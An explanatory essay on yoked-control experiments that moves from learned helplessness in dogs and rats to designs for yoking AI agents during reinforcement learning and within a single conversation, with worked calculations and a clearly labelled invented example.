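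The choice of measure adds to the uncertainty. According to *Encore*, a review of animal models of stress and depression, difficulty in escaping correlates poorly with other behavioural measures. A recent procedure designed to separate helplessness from conditioned fear failed to produce robust differences. Much of the evidence for the 2016 reversal comes from one group of researchers at the University of Colorado, so more independent triadic experiments would help.

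### Female rats

Almost all the evidence that control protects rats came from males. Baratta, Leslie and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioural and neural sequelae of stressor exposure are not modulated by controllability*, ran the full three-group experiment with females. The females that could end the shock learned to do so, but they still showed the same changes as their yoked partners in fear, exploration of a young rat and escape from a shuttle box.

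Learned helplessness doesn't easily explain why control failed to protect these females. They had control and used it as well as males do, so they had little opportunity to learn that nothing they did would work. Default passivity fits better if protection depends on how an animal learns its response. Baratta and colleagues propose that females turned the wheel out of habit, without tracking the connection between turning and relief as males did. When the experimenters blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, control did protect females.

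However, other results in females are mixed. In *Neurogenesis and Helplessness Are Mediated by Controllability in Males*, Shors, Mathew and colleagues (2007) used footshock instead of tailshock and also found no effect of control on helplessness in females. But even males without earlier shock were more likely than these females to fail the helplessness test, so the test may have been too easy for females to reveal a benefit of control. The review *Raphe-Hippocampal Serotonin Neurotransmission In The Sex Related Differences of Adaptation to Stress* describes another experiment in which being able to escape footshock reduced helplessness in both sexes.

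The conclusion that control does not protect females may therefore apply only to the tailshock procedure developed for males, as *Inhibition of a Descending Prefrontal Circuit Prevents Ketamine-Induced Stress Resilience in Females* notes. Baratta and colleagues suggest trying a task in which the rate of responding is more closely linked to the rate of relief, because such tasks encourage animals to track what their responses achieve.

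Control does affect females on at least one measure. In the first session of the experiment by Levy and colleagues, corticosterone rose to 49.1 micrograms per decilitre in females with control and 64.5 in yoked females. In males it rose to 42.3 and 41.2, which did not differ reliably. The experiment was small, with eight rats in each group, but it repeated the earlier finding that control does not reduce corticosterone in males and showed that this finding does not extend to females. Control seems to change only later behaviour in males and only the immediate hormone response in females.

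### Cause, shock and belief

The yoked design supports three common claims about the classic result to very different degrees: that lack of control caused the difference between the groups, that shock alone has no effect, and that the animals came to believe that responding was futile.

The yoked comparison directly tests whether control caused the difference between the groups, provided that assignment and matching were sound and both groups could predict the shocks equally well. (*Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* notes that some researchers think the unpredictability of the shocks is the real cause.) But the same difference can be described as lack of control causing the yoked dogs to fail or as control causing the other dogs to succeed. The 2016 reversal changes only this explanation, not the finding that control caused the difference.

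The claim that shock alone has no effect has much weaker support. It rests on small groups in which animals that could control the shock did not differ reliably from untreated animals, and only on certain tests. In male rats, corticosterone was about 36 times as high in those with control as in those left in their home cages, although restraint probably contributed. *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit* reports that escapable and inescapable shock increased activity in part of the habenula, a brain region that sends signals to the raphe, and that the increases did not differ. If passivity is the default response to shock, the claim is false even for the shuttle box, because the yoked group's passivity is the effect of shock when nothing counteracts it.

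The design does not measure belief. Even fruit flies that can't control a series of shocks behave differently afterwards from partners that can. *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies* concludes that the yoked flies may be helpless in the psychological sense, but that this can't be proven to cause their slower walking and poorer learning. The rats' difficulty learning when relief was slightly delayed is better evidence of a learning problem, but that need not come from a belief. The raphe also sends signals to a region needed for learning which responses work, so prolonged shock might impair learning for a few days without the animal concluding anything about its responses.

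With people, an experimenter can measure expectations separately or change them without changing actual control. The yoked participants in Ligneul and colleagues' experiment seemed to need more evidence before treating a new task as controllable, which suggests that their expectations had changed. In Glass and Singer's noise experiment, students who wrongly thought they had a working button did as well as those who had one. Believing in control can therefore protect people who have none, but it doesn't follow that students without a button did worse because they believed that nothing they did would help.

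## Yoking AI agents while they are being trained

With an AI agent, an experimenter can do something impossible with a dog, which is to copy the subject and give control to only one of the copies. The treatment can be a period of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned most. Training changes the agent's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how its neural network turns an input into an output. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. The test can then be further training on a new task. (Yoking is also possible within a single conversation, where the weights do not change.)

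### Receiving a partner's rewards or learning from its record

Researchers have yoked agents during training in two ways. In reward yoking, the yoked agent chooses its own actions but receives the rewards that its partner earned. In record yoking, the yoked agent learns from a record of what its partner saw and did and the rewards that followed, without acting itself during training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction between on-policy learning, where a model learns from outputs it has just produced, and off-policy learning, where the outputs come from elsewhere.

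| Agent | Whose actions does it learn from? | Do the rewards depend on those actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Its own | Yes |
| Reward-yoked | Its own | No |
| Record-yoked | Its partner's | Yes |

Only reward yoking puts an agent in the position of the yoked dog, which could press its panel but with no effect. Suppose the partner gets a reward 90% of the time when it presses a button and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A reward-yoked agent is equally likely to get a reward whether it presses or not. A record-yoked agent's training data contains both rates, so it can learn that pressing makes a reward more likely, which makes it more like a dog that watches another dog work the panel.

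When reward yoking uses identical copies, each copy needs to choose its actions using its own random draws. If both copies use the same random numbers, or always take the action they rate highest, they will start by making the same choices. The partner's rewards will then also correspond to the yoked copy's actions, so the yoked copy will have something very like control until the two diverge.

### Rewards that push in no direction

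A small calculation shows what reward yoking does to a simple learner. Suppose an agent presses a button with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the agent's only weight, so a higher z makes pressing more likely. After each action, the simplest policy-gradient method changes z in proportion to the reward times the slope, with respect to z, of the logarithm of that action's probability. This slope is 1 − p after a press and −p otherwise. A positive reward therefore raises z if the agent pressed and lowers it if the agent didn't.

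If the average reward is r whichever action the agent takes, the expected change is proportional to

p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)pr = 0.

For example, an agent that presses 80% of the time presses four times as often as it holds back, but each press moves z only a quarter as far as holding back does. These effects cancel at every step, whatever the value of r, so it does not matter that the partner earns more as it learns.

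If the average reward is r₁ after a press and r₀ otherwise, the expected change is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀). When each reward is either 1 or 0, r₁ and r₀ are the two probabilities in Maier and Seligman's definition of control, so the expected change is zero exactly when the agent has no control. The agent does not have to notice its lack of control or form any expectation about it.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same result for language models that learn from an unreliable grader, and tested it by training a small model to write Python programs. When the grader rewarded 50% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones, the model's accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 8.0 points when the grader was always right. When the grader rewarded 50% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones, accuracy fell from about 13% almost to zero. Yoking can therefore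 have a large effect if it leaves even a modest link between action and reward.

Even when the expected change is zero, the agent can change by chance. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene becomes more or less common through luck alone. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of attempts in each update, so quadrupling the attempts halves them. They also shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, so an agent that happens to drift towards never pressing may stay there for a long time. One passive yoked agent is therefore weak evidence, and in a large group some agents should drift towards pressing.

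Practical training methods can also produce systematic changes from random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Other families of models often gained nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of an output. They think clipping strengthened the model's existing habit of writing computer code as it reasoned.

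In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt this explanation because clipping affected at most 0.2% of that model's output and the model often improved without it. But they found that under random rewards the model's answers became steadily more predictable with clipping and more varied without it. An agent without control can therefore change in a consistent way even though its rewards favour no action. Before attributing such a change to lack of control, an experimenter should check whether it also occurs in another model and without clipping.

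### When doing nothing is the best policy

Now suppose that each press costs c. Pressing earns r − c on average and not pressing earns r, so the expected change in z is proportional to

p(1 − p)[(r − c) − r] = −cp(1 − p).

This is always negative, so the agent presses less and less. Not pressing is the best policy for a yoked agent, because pressing carries a penalty and doesn't change the other rewards. An agent that becomes passive during the treatment has therefore learned its situation correctly. The same may be true of the yoked dogs that stopped pressing after about 30 shocks, since pressing takes effort. Passivity during the treatment therefore doesn't show whether the agent will have trouble learning later.

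The test should not depend on the same response either. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an agent that presses half the time and about 0.01 for one that presses 1% of the time. If pressing starts to earn a reward, the second agent will at first learn about 25 times more slowly, even if the treatment did not affect its general ability to learn. An experimenter could easily mistake this slow learning for helplessness, but it is closer to the habit of staying still that critics proposed to explain the rats' behavior.

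### Two copies of a language model

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), Marc-André Schulz of the University of Tübingen used reward yoking to test whether control affects how fast a model later learns something new. Schulz worked with copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and trained 37.7 million weights in each. The copies played a text game in which they answered A or B twice. Before the treatment, Schulz had already taught the model to answer B and then A, the response that would earn the reward.

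Each copy then played 512 times, in 64 batches of eight, with one update to its weights after each batch. The controlling copy received a reward on 90% of the plays in which it answered B then A, and on 10% of the others. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2, a fifth of a reward, each time their first answer was B, to represent the effort of pressing a panel.

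Across eight pairs, the controlling copies answered B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies most often answered A twice, which avoids the penalty, as the calculation above predicts. Schulz considered this part of the treatment and measured learning in a separate test.

For the test, Schulz kept only the weights, clearing the text of the earlier games and resetting the optimizer, the part of the training program that sets the size of each update. He also rescaled parts of both networks, because differences in scale can affect how fast a network learns without changing its answers. The copies then learned a similar game with new letters, in separate runs for each of the four possible correct sequences. Schulz measured how much each copy improved on its own starting score, averaged over a run of 32 updates.

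The controlling copies improved by 4.02 points more than their twins, on a scale where one reward is worth 100 points. The controlling copy improved more in all eight pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.0078, the lowest this test can produce with eight pairs. Both groups reached nearly the same high score after 16 updates, so control affected how fast they learned but not how well they did in the end.

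Measuring each copy's improvement from its own starting point can make a copy that starts low look better than it should. When the correct sequence was the same letter twice, the controlling copies' probability of giving it started behind by 2.36 points for one letter and 0.88 for the other. But after four updates it was ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points, which a low start cannot explain.

All eight pairs came from one trained starting model, like eight pairs of clones of the same dog. Schulz therefore trained eight more starting models and ran three pairs from each. The controlling copies improved by an average of 3.02 points more than the yoked copies, and were ahead for all eight models. Their lead was only 0.61 points, and not reliably above zero, when the correct sequence was the reverse of the one rewarded during treatment. Every copy had kept practising that reversed sequence in a second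 game, so they all had less left to learn. Schulz also tested four starting versions of a model about three times as large, and the average difference over all four sequences was 3.90 points.

### An untreated group of copies

The first eight pairs had no untreated group, but Schulz added one in a further comparison using the eight new starting models. These reference copies made the same updates for the second game as all the others but learned nothing from rewards. They are like rats that are placed in the apparatus but not shocked.

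| Comparison | Difference in improvement, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controlling minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Controlling minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

Schulz concludes that control mostly helped the copies that had it, because the yoked copies learned about as fast as copies with no reward training. In the dog experiments, the yoked animals did much worse than the untreated ones. Under the revised theory of 2016, control also protects, but it does so by restraining a stress response, which the copies do not have. Schulz therefore regards the copies' gain as a separate effect of control that comes from reward learning itself.

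These figures could still hide some harm from the meaningless rewards. The yoked copies could not affect their rewards, but they could avoid the cost, so by the strict definition they controlled part of what happened to them. If learning to avoid the cost improved their later learning by 2 points, the meaningless rewards could have worsened it by about 1.4, and the net gain would still be 0.56. Schulz acknowledges that the comparison gives only the net effect. Another group that faced the cost but received no rewards would help separate the two effects. The copies also received nothing like a shock they could not stop, so the experiment does not show what uncontrollable penalties would do.

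Another complication is that control led the controlling copies to give one sequence almost every time, and practising that sequence might be what helped them. Schulz tested this with another group, which learned to imitate the controlling copies' answers but didn't receive their rewards. The imitators improved by 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the controlling copies. Most of the benefit in this experiment could therefore have come from what the controlling copies practised.

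### The same answers with different rewards

In a second experiment, Schulz removed the difference between the copies' practice by writing all the answers in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. Two of the eight plays in every batch had the answer B then A. In each batch, one copy was rewarded for those two plays, and its twin was rewarded for two plays picked without regard to the answer. Neither copy received any penalties.

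The new task used a different format and required three answers in a row, each chosen from three options. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved faster than their yoked partners in all 16 pairs. Over the first eight updates, their probability of giving the correct sequence rose by an average of 8.67 points more than their partners' did.

Neither copy chose its answers, so neither had control in the everyday sense. Schulz argues that control, as psychologists of animal learning define it, requires only that rewards depend on the responses a subject carries out. The closest animal parallel may be the dogs that experimenters pulled across the barrier on leashes. They did not choose to cross, but they found that crossing ended the shock. The experiment is good evidence that a link between answer and reward speeds later learning, but it does not test whether choosing the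 answer would speed it further.

The link between answers and rewards may matter only because it gives training a steady direction. When rewards always follow the sequence B then A, every update pushes the same way, while the other copy's updates largely cancel. Schulz leaves open whether a steady push would be enough. It might be, since the imitators in the first experiment got most of the benefit without any rewards. An experiment could test this by keeping the rewards dependent on the answers but changing the rewarded sequence every few updates. The copy would then always have control, but its training would have no lasting direction.

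To find the source of the advantage in the first experiment, Schulz also built a simplified mathematical model of each copy, combining its starting answers with a description of how one training step would shift them. Before the test, these models predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points for the four sequences, and the actual advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz gave both twins the same description of how training shifts answers but kept their different starting answers, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. The controlling copies learned faster because each training step moved their answers further in the right direction, which a test of their answers alone would not have revealed.

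The experiments used two small models, simple games and a rule that the copies already knew, and the treatment lasted only 64 updates. Other researchers have found that networks trained for a long time on changing targets become worse at learning new tasks, so much longer training on meaningless rewards might do harm that Schulz's yoked copies did not show.

### Agents that learn from another agent's play

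Record yoking comes from a different animal experiment. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two kittens so that one moved about and the other went wherever the first took it. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that moved itself developed adequate vision.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an equivalent of the yoked control for agents that play Atari video games. An active agent played and learned as usual. A passive agent with the same design but different starting weights trained on the same data in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally played much worse than the active ones.

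Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the record. These agents estimate how much reward each action will bring and usually take the one with the highest estimate. The record mostly contains actions that the active agent already favoured, so the passive agent has to estimate the others from similar cases, and some of its estimates are too high. An active agent that overrated an action would try it, do worse than expected and correct the estimate. The passive agent can't try anything until it plays the game itself. It then takes the overrated action and ends up in situations that the record barely covers, where its estimates are worse.

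An alternative explanation is that errors compound, because these agents learn partly from their own estimates of future reward. But when the researchers had passive agents learn from the active agent's estimates instead, the performance gap shrank only a little. More training on the same data made passive agents worse, so undertraining was not the cause. Passive agents did better when the active agent acted more randomly, which gave the data a wider range of actions. The gap became much smaller when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

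Later work has mostly confirmed this account. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) also found that passive agents tend to do worse, and that their networks have lower rank, meaning roughly that they use fewer independent features to tell situations apart. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that learn to predict their surroundings and then practise on their own predictions. Across 31 tasks, passive agents again did worse on many after straying into unfamiliar situations. Adding about 10% of their own experience usually restored their performance. Records that included deliberate exploration also helped, but records of expert play alone made performance worse.

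The rewards in the passive agents' training data depended on actions throughout, so these agents are not an AI equivalent of the helpless dogs. The researchers also tested them on the task they had been learning, so their poor results show how hard it is to learn that task without acting. The results don't show whether a lack of control makes an agent slower to learn a different task afterwards.

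### What identical copies can and cannot fix

Identical copies of an agent are equally sensitive at the start of training, so using them removes the bias that Church traced to differences between animals. It also prevents a selection like Brady's, which gave the quickest animals control over the shocks.

The copies soon diverge because they choose actions at random, and even their first update may make them different. As Schulz points out, these chance differences do not favour either role on average, but they can be large in any one pair. In a small trial, Chen, Shi and colleagues trained agents on identical data from almost the same starting weights, and the agents still ended up performing very differently. An experimenter therefore needs many pairs. It would also help to run some pairs in which both copies have control, to see how much they can differ by chance alone.

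Starting both agents from the same weights does not solve the problem with record yoking either. In one experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues made the passive agent an exact copy of a trained active agent, then trained it on the active agent's further play. The passive agent's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Church's argument about changes from moment to moment may also hold here. In the two-action example, a reward changes the agent most when p is near one half. The controlling copy's rewards rise as its choices become settled, but the yoked copy may still be undecided when it receives those same rewards, and random draws don't remove this difference in timing.

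A harder problem arises when different actions lead to different observations. Suppose two copies are fixing a computer program, and the controlling copy opens the faulty file while its yoked twin opens another. The twin then works from different text, so the later reward may mean something different to it. If the experimenter shows the twin the faulty file anyway, the twin no longer controls what it sees, and the setup starts to resemble record yoking. Schulz's button game largely avoids this problem because very little of the text depends on a copy's answers.

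### Matching the training itself

| What to match | How a difference can arise | What an experimenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sequence | Costs depend on each copy's own actions | Leave out costs, or report rewards and costs separately |
| Number of updates | One copy solves the task and stops sooner | Fix the number in advance |
| Observations | Different actions lead to different situations | Use a task in which actions barely change what the agent sees, or write the actions in advance |
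| Update size | The same reward changes some policies more than others | Measure how far each copy's weights move |

Schulz's first experiment matched the rewards and the number of updates, but not the costs. The controlling copies incurred the cost in at least 4,039 plays and the yoked copies in at most 1,727. The yoked copies therefore received the same rewards at less than half the cost, a little like Brady's yoked monkeys, which did not have to press the lever.

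The rewards also affected the two groups' weights differently, even though both groups received the same rewards and the same number of updates. Schulz's method compares the result of each play with the average of the other seven in its batch. If all eight answers are the same, the differences add up to zero and the rewards have no effect on that update. The controlling copies gave a different answer in only 57 plays, so all eight answers must have been the same in at least 455 of their 512 batches. The yoked copies gave more varied answers, so their rewards would have affected many more updates. The optimizer may have reduced this difference somewhat, since it adjusts the size of each step.

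## Yoking a language-model agent within one conversation

An experimenter can also yoke a language-model agent without training it. The agent's weights stay fixed, unlike those of Schulz's yoked copies, so earlier events can affect it only through its context, the text it reads before each reply. The context includes its instructions, its earlier replies and the results of its actions. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) call the resulting state an in-context state because it disappears when the experimenter starts a new conversation.

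Controlling and yoked copies that behave differently on a test should behave alike in a new conversation. If they don't, something outside the conversation has preserved the difference, such as a file of notes that the system reads at the start of each conversation.

Because the weights do not change, any copy that reads a transcript as its own past is in the same position as the agent that produced it. The experimenter can therefore test one yoked history on many new tasks, using a fresh copy for each so that one test does not affect the next, as it did with the dogs in the shuttle box. But with fixed weights, control can matter only through the pattern it leaves in the text. Trouble ends after a particular action in the controlling agent's transcript, but not after any consistent action in the yoked agent's.

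### What stands in for shock

A dog new to the shuttle box runs and jumps until the shock stops, so it is clear that dogs try to end shock. It is less clear that a language-model agent tries to end error messages. The agent may treat them simply as information and may have no inclination to stop them.

| Stand-in for shock | How a controlling agent could end it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | By finding the function that repairs the service | Most messages describe a mistake in one particular call |
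| Rejected answers | By finding a kind of answer that the user accepts | The agent may know that its answer was right |
| Blocked tools | By finding the function that unblocks them | Blocking also limits how much work the agent can do |

One test is to give the agent an action that stops the event but has a drawback, such as using up one of a limited number of calls. For comparison, the same action should also stop a harmless message. If the agent uses the action more often to stop errors than to stop harmless messages, it treats errors as something to end. When the event also blocks the agent's work, the agent has a practical reason to stop it, so using the action doesn't show that the event is unpleasant in itself.

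*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes a simple exit in which the model was told it could write SWITCHCONVERSATION if it would prefer to move to a new interaction and have its context cleared. The model was also told that this would not affect the current conversation, so the word only recorded a preference, whereas the controlling agent in a yoked experiment needs an exit that works.

Distress-like wording is a poorer guide than a model's actions. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models puzzles and ordinary questions and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. With seven rejections, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or higher. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%. Further training on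 only 280 pairs of replies cut Gemma's high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3% across the tests. How a model writes about failure therefore depends heavily on its training, and may not show whether the model would give anything up to stop the rejections.

### Replaying a partner's pauses

A service pause is a convenient event to use. Suppose an agent has to enter records in a database through a service that sometimes pauses. During a pause, every call gets the reply "Service paused." The agent has six maintenance functions with uninformative names, one of which ends the pause. If the controlling agent doesn't call that function, the pause ends by itself after eight turns, where a turn is one reply from the agent and one from the service.

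The yoked agent has the same six functions, but none of them does anything. Its pauses begin and end on the same turns as its partner's, no matter which functions it calls. Between pauses, the service carries out each agent's calls normally, so the experimenter replays only the pauses and never shows one agent the results of the other's work.

The message should appear on every turn of a pause, since an agent may reply without calling a function. The treatment should last a fixed number of turns, with no way to quit, because a yoked agent that stopped early would miss some of its partner's pauses. The yoked agent will sometimes, by chance, call the right function on the turn when its partner ends the pause. The experimenter should count these coincidences and report how many controlling agents found the function that worked. The controlling agent can also tell when a pause is about to end,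 so separating control from prediction would require another yoked copy that receives a feedback signal.

As in training, identical copies can still diverge by chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared 22 models on 108 tasks, with three attempts per model at each task. In 22.5% of model-task combinations, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. After a model called a tool that most successful attempts had not used, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to also be to such a tool. Small chance differences can therefore grow during a conversation.

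### Matching what the agents read

Matching the pauses does not match everything in the context, because each agent also reads its own earlier replies. In one test, Soligo and colleagues replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a note that they had been omitted, but kept the user's rejections. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies to impossible puzzles scored 5 or higher for frustration, compared with about 80% in full conversations. A yoked agent that writes one discouraged reply may therefore continue in the same tone because that reply stays in its context. This would still be an effect of the treatment, but it may have little to do with control.

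An experimenter can remove this difference by writing two versions of the treatment transcript in advance. Both would contain the same calls in the same order and the same number of pauses, each of the same length. In the controlling version, pauses would end just after the agent called the working function, and in the yoked version they would end on other turns. Each copy of the model would read one version as its own past and then start the test. No copy would have chosen its actions, but when Soligo and colleagues put a whole history into a single user message, Gemma expressed about as much frustration as in a normal conversation. For this measure, at least, the content of the history seems to matter more than whether the model has just written it.

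The wording should not describe the state the experimenter hopes to produce. Schulz and Scheuber give the example of a study in which chatbots bet on a losing slot machine. Half the versions of the instructions said the machine might have hidden patterns, and the reasoning that the researchers scored as an illusion of control was most prominent in those versions. Telling an agent in a yoked experiment that nothing it does seems to help would have the same fault, whereas "Service paused" at least leaves the agent to work that out.

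The untreated agent could do the same data entry for the same number of turns, with no pauses and with occasional harmless notices of the same length as the pause message. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) padded a neutral message with meaningless identifiers to match the length of an error message. But an untreated agent whose calls all work will complete more records and gain a longer history of success, which may itself encourage it. A second untreated copy that goes straight to the test would help measure this effect, like the home-cage rats in the Japanese ulcer experiment.

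The test should be a solvable task in a different service, with different function names. If the names were the same, an agent might fail merely by copying an old call. A fresh copy of the agent should usually solve the task in several steps, because a test that is too easy may hide a difference. The agent should also have an explicit way to quit, so that the experimenter can distinguish an agent that stops trying from one that keeps making useless calls until it runs out of turns.

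### When the feedback does not fit

Unlike a shock to a dog, feedback to a language model usually refers to a particular action. Suppose the controlling agent enters a date incorrectly and gets the error "Invalid date format." If its yoked partner was searching for a customer's name on that turn, the same message makes no sense. Any later difference between the two agents might then come from the confusing message rather than the lack of control.

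In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much mismatched feedback can harm an agent. Their agents answered questions by searching an encyclopedia. The instructions and tools stayed the same, but the searches returned either the right pages, passages from the wrong pages, or no evidence. The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

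| What the searches returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| The right pages | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Passages from the wrong pages | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Both models did much worse with the wrong passages than with no evidence. Qwen scored only 9.5 even when the passages were on a related topic. If an experimenter replayed one agent's search results to another, the yoked agent would therefore do badly during the treatment even if control made no difference. It might recover quickly afterwards, since Qwen scored 39.1 when only an early result was misleading and later searches could return the right pages. Zhang and colleagues did not give their agents a new task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wrong passages would impair later performance on one.

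Replacing specific errors with a message such as "Service paused" solves most of this problem, because the message fits any call. But the yoked agent can still correctly infer that something is broken. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its maintenance functions are all useless, and that otherwise each attempt has a 50% chance of ending the pause. After eight failed attempts, it should put the chance that they are all useless at 93%. The controlling agent has no reason to think so, because it has found a function that works.

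The experimenter cannot remove this inference entirely, because it is what the agents learn from the treatment. According to Maier and Seligman's original theory, the yoked dogs had also learned correctly that nothing they did in the harness mattered, and their mistake was to apply this in the shuttle box. An agent that quits a second task in the same broken service makes no such mistake. The experimenter should therefore tell all the agents, truthfully, that the new task uses a separate service that works. If the difference between the groups then disappears, the yoked agents had probably drawn a sensible conclusion about the old service. If it persists even after the yoked agents' calls begin to work, it looks more like the slowness to notice success that the theory predicts.

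When an experiment has to use specific feedback, such as corrections to an answer, the experimenter can add a fourth group to measure how much the mismatch matters. These agents would receive harmless messages that fit their actions as badly as the yoked group's messages do. For example, an agent that searched for a customer might be told that a backup had finished, but its search would still work. To check that the two groups' messages fit equally badly, people or another model could rate how well each message fits the preceding call, without knowing which group it came from.

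It also helps to ask the agents what they have concluded, without letting the questions affect the rest of the experiment. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, gave a model a questionnaire about negative mood in a separate branch of the conversation, which kept the questions and answers out of the main run. A yoked experiment could use a separate branch to ask whether the service is broken, whether a correct call to the new service would work, and whether the situation is a test. In conversations that Soligo and colleagues quote, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that the user might be testing whether it would eventually make up an answer, and Grok 4.1 suspected an attempt to get around its safety rules. An agent that thinks it is in a test may persist or quit for reasons unrelated to control. An agent's stated beliefs may not explain its behaviour, but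 a large difference in those beliefs between the groups would be a warning.

### Two hundred invented triplets

Suppose an experimenter runs 200 matched triplets through the pause experiment and records which agents quit the new task. The controlling agent quits in 24 triplets, the yoked agent in 60 and the untreated agent in 20. In 10 triplets, both the controlling and the yoked agent quit.

| | Yoked agent quits | Yoked agent continues | Total |
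|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Controlling agent quits** | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| **Controlling agent continues** | 50 | 126 | 176 |
| **Total** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, those in which one partner quits and the other does not. If control made no difference, each kind of discordant pair should occur about 32 times. Instead, the yoked agent is the only one to quit in 50 pairs, and the controlling agent in 14. The test statistic is

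(50 − 14)² / (50 + 14) = 1,296 / 64 = 20.25.

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about seven times in a million. The yoked agents quit 18 percentage points more often than the controlling agents (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 25 points).

The calculation treats the triplets as independent, which they may not be. If only 20 test tasks are each used for ten triplets, one unusual task can affect ten results. If the differences between partners correlate at 0.2 within a task, the effective statistic falls to about 7.2 and the probability rises to about 0.007. The result would still be fairly strong, but much weaker than if the triplets were independent. The experimenter should treat each task, not each triplet, as the unit of analysis, or use more tasks with fewer triplets per task.

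The controlling agents quit 2 points more often than the untreated agents, so the pauses seem to have had little effect on agents that could end them. But this estimate is imprecise. If the controlling and untreated agents both quit in four triplets, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points fewer to 8 points more. As with the dogs, comparing the three groups also can't show whether lack of control encouraged quitting or control prevented the pauses from encouraging it.

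If the pauses were properly matched, the result would be good evidence that control over them affected how often this model quit these tasks. Other models might behave differently, since models vary so much in how they react to rejection. If the experimenter had replayed specific errors instead of pauses, interpreting the result would also depend on the fourth group, which received harmless but ill-fitting messages. Mismatch could account for nearly all the extra quitting if 55 of that group's 200 agents quit, but it would be a poor explanation if only 22 did.

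Quitting more often may be a reasonable decision rather than a sign of helplessness if the agent has been told to save calls or doubts that the new service works. The theory also predicts that yoked agents will be slower to learn from success, so the experimenter should compare what the agents do after their first successful call. If yoked agents then persist as long as controlling ones, they were probably just more pessimistic at the start.

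A language model's training data may also include the usual results of such experiments. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), for example, describes a human version with 96 students, in which those who could not stop a noise were later slower and failed more often. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result from the same text. When they tried this on a study of anxiety in GPT-4, three other models correctly predicted the direction and size of the changes in its questionnaire scores. If other developers' models predicted the 18-point difference in quitting, the experiment could not show whether the agent had undergone a process like the dogs' or had only produced a plausible continuation of a familiar story. The difference in behaviour would still be real and would matter to anyone who uses the agent.

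The result would be even weaker evidence about welfare. An agent can quit because it estimates that further calls will fail, without feeling anything. Equal quitting wouldn't show that the pauses had no effect on the agent, either. Jhaveri and colleagues use "functional welfare" for behaviour and dispositions that vary with how well a model represents itself as doing, whether or not it has feelings that matter morally. Even for this weaker idea, they want several measures to change together and the state to predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a count of quits meets neither requirement.

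### Recent studies with a group missing

Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce a comparable state in them. Most compared the machine with an identical copy without the same history. None of the studies that described a language model's state in psychiatric terms had produced that state solely through the consequences of the model's own actions, as a yoked experiment would.

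Research on tool failures comes closest to supplying a controlling group. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 questions and 4,450 functions for answering them. In one condition, a function that the agent tried to use became unavailable, but there was always another way to reach the answer. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. These models are old by now, so we can infer little about current agents from the size of the drop.

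The agents that met a failure could still get around it, so they correspond to the group with control. Those without failures roughly correspond to untreated agents. There was no yoked group and no separate test. The failure also removed a route to the answer, so the agents may have done worse simply because the remaining problem was harder. For each of the five main models, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results in more than half of the unsuccessful attempts, which suggests poor searching more than giving up.

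In another condition, Wang and colleagues gave agents only functions that could not solve the problem. Llama 3.3 often gave up, which was the right response here, while Qwen 2.5 tended to continue until its turns ran out. To study helplessness, the researchers would have had to follow the impossible problem with a solvable one and compare these agents with others that had been able to solve the first.

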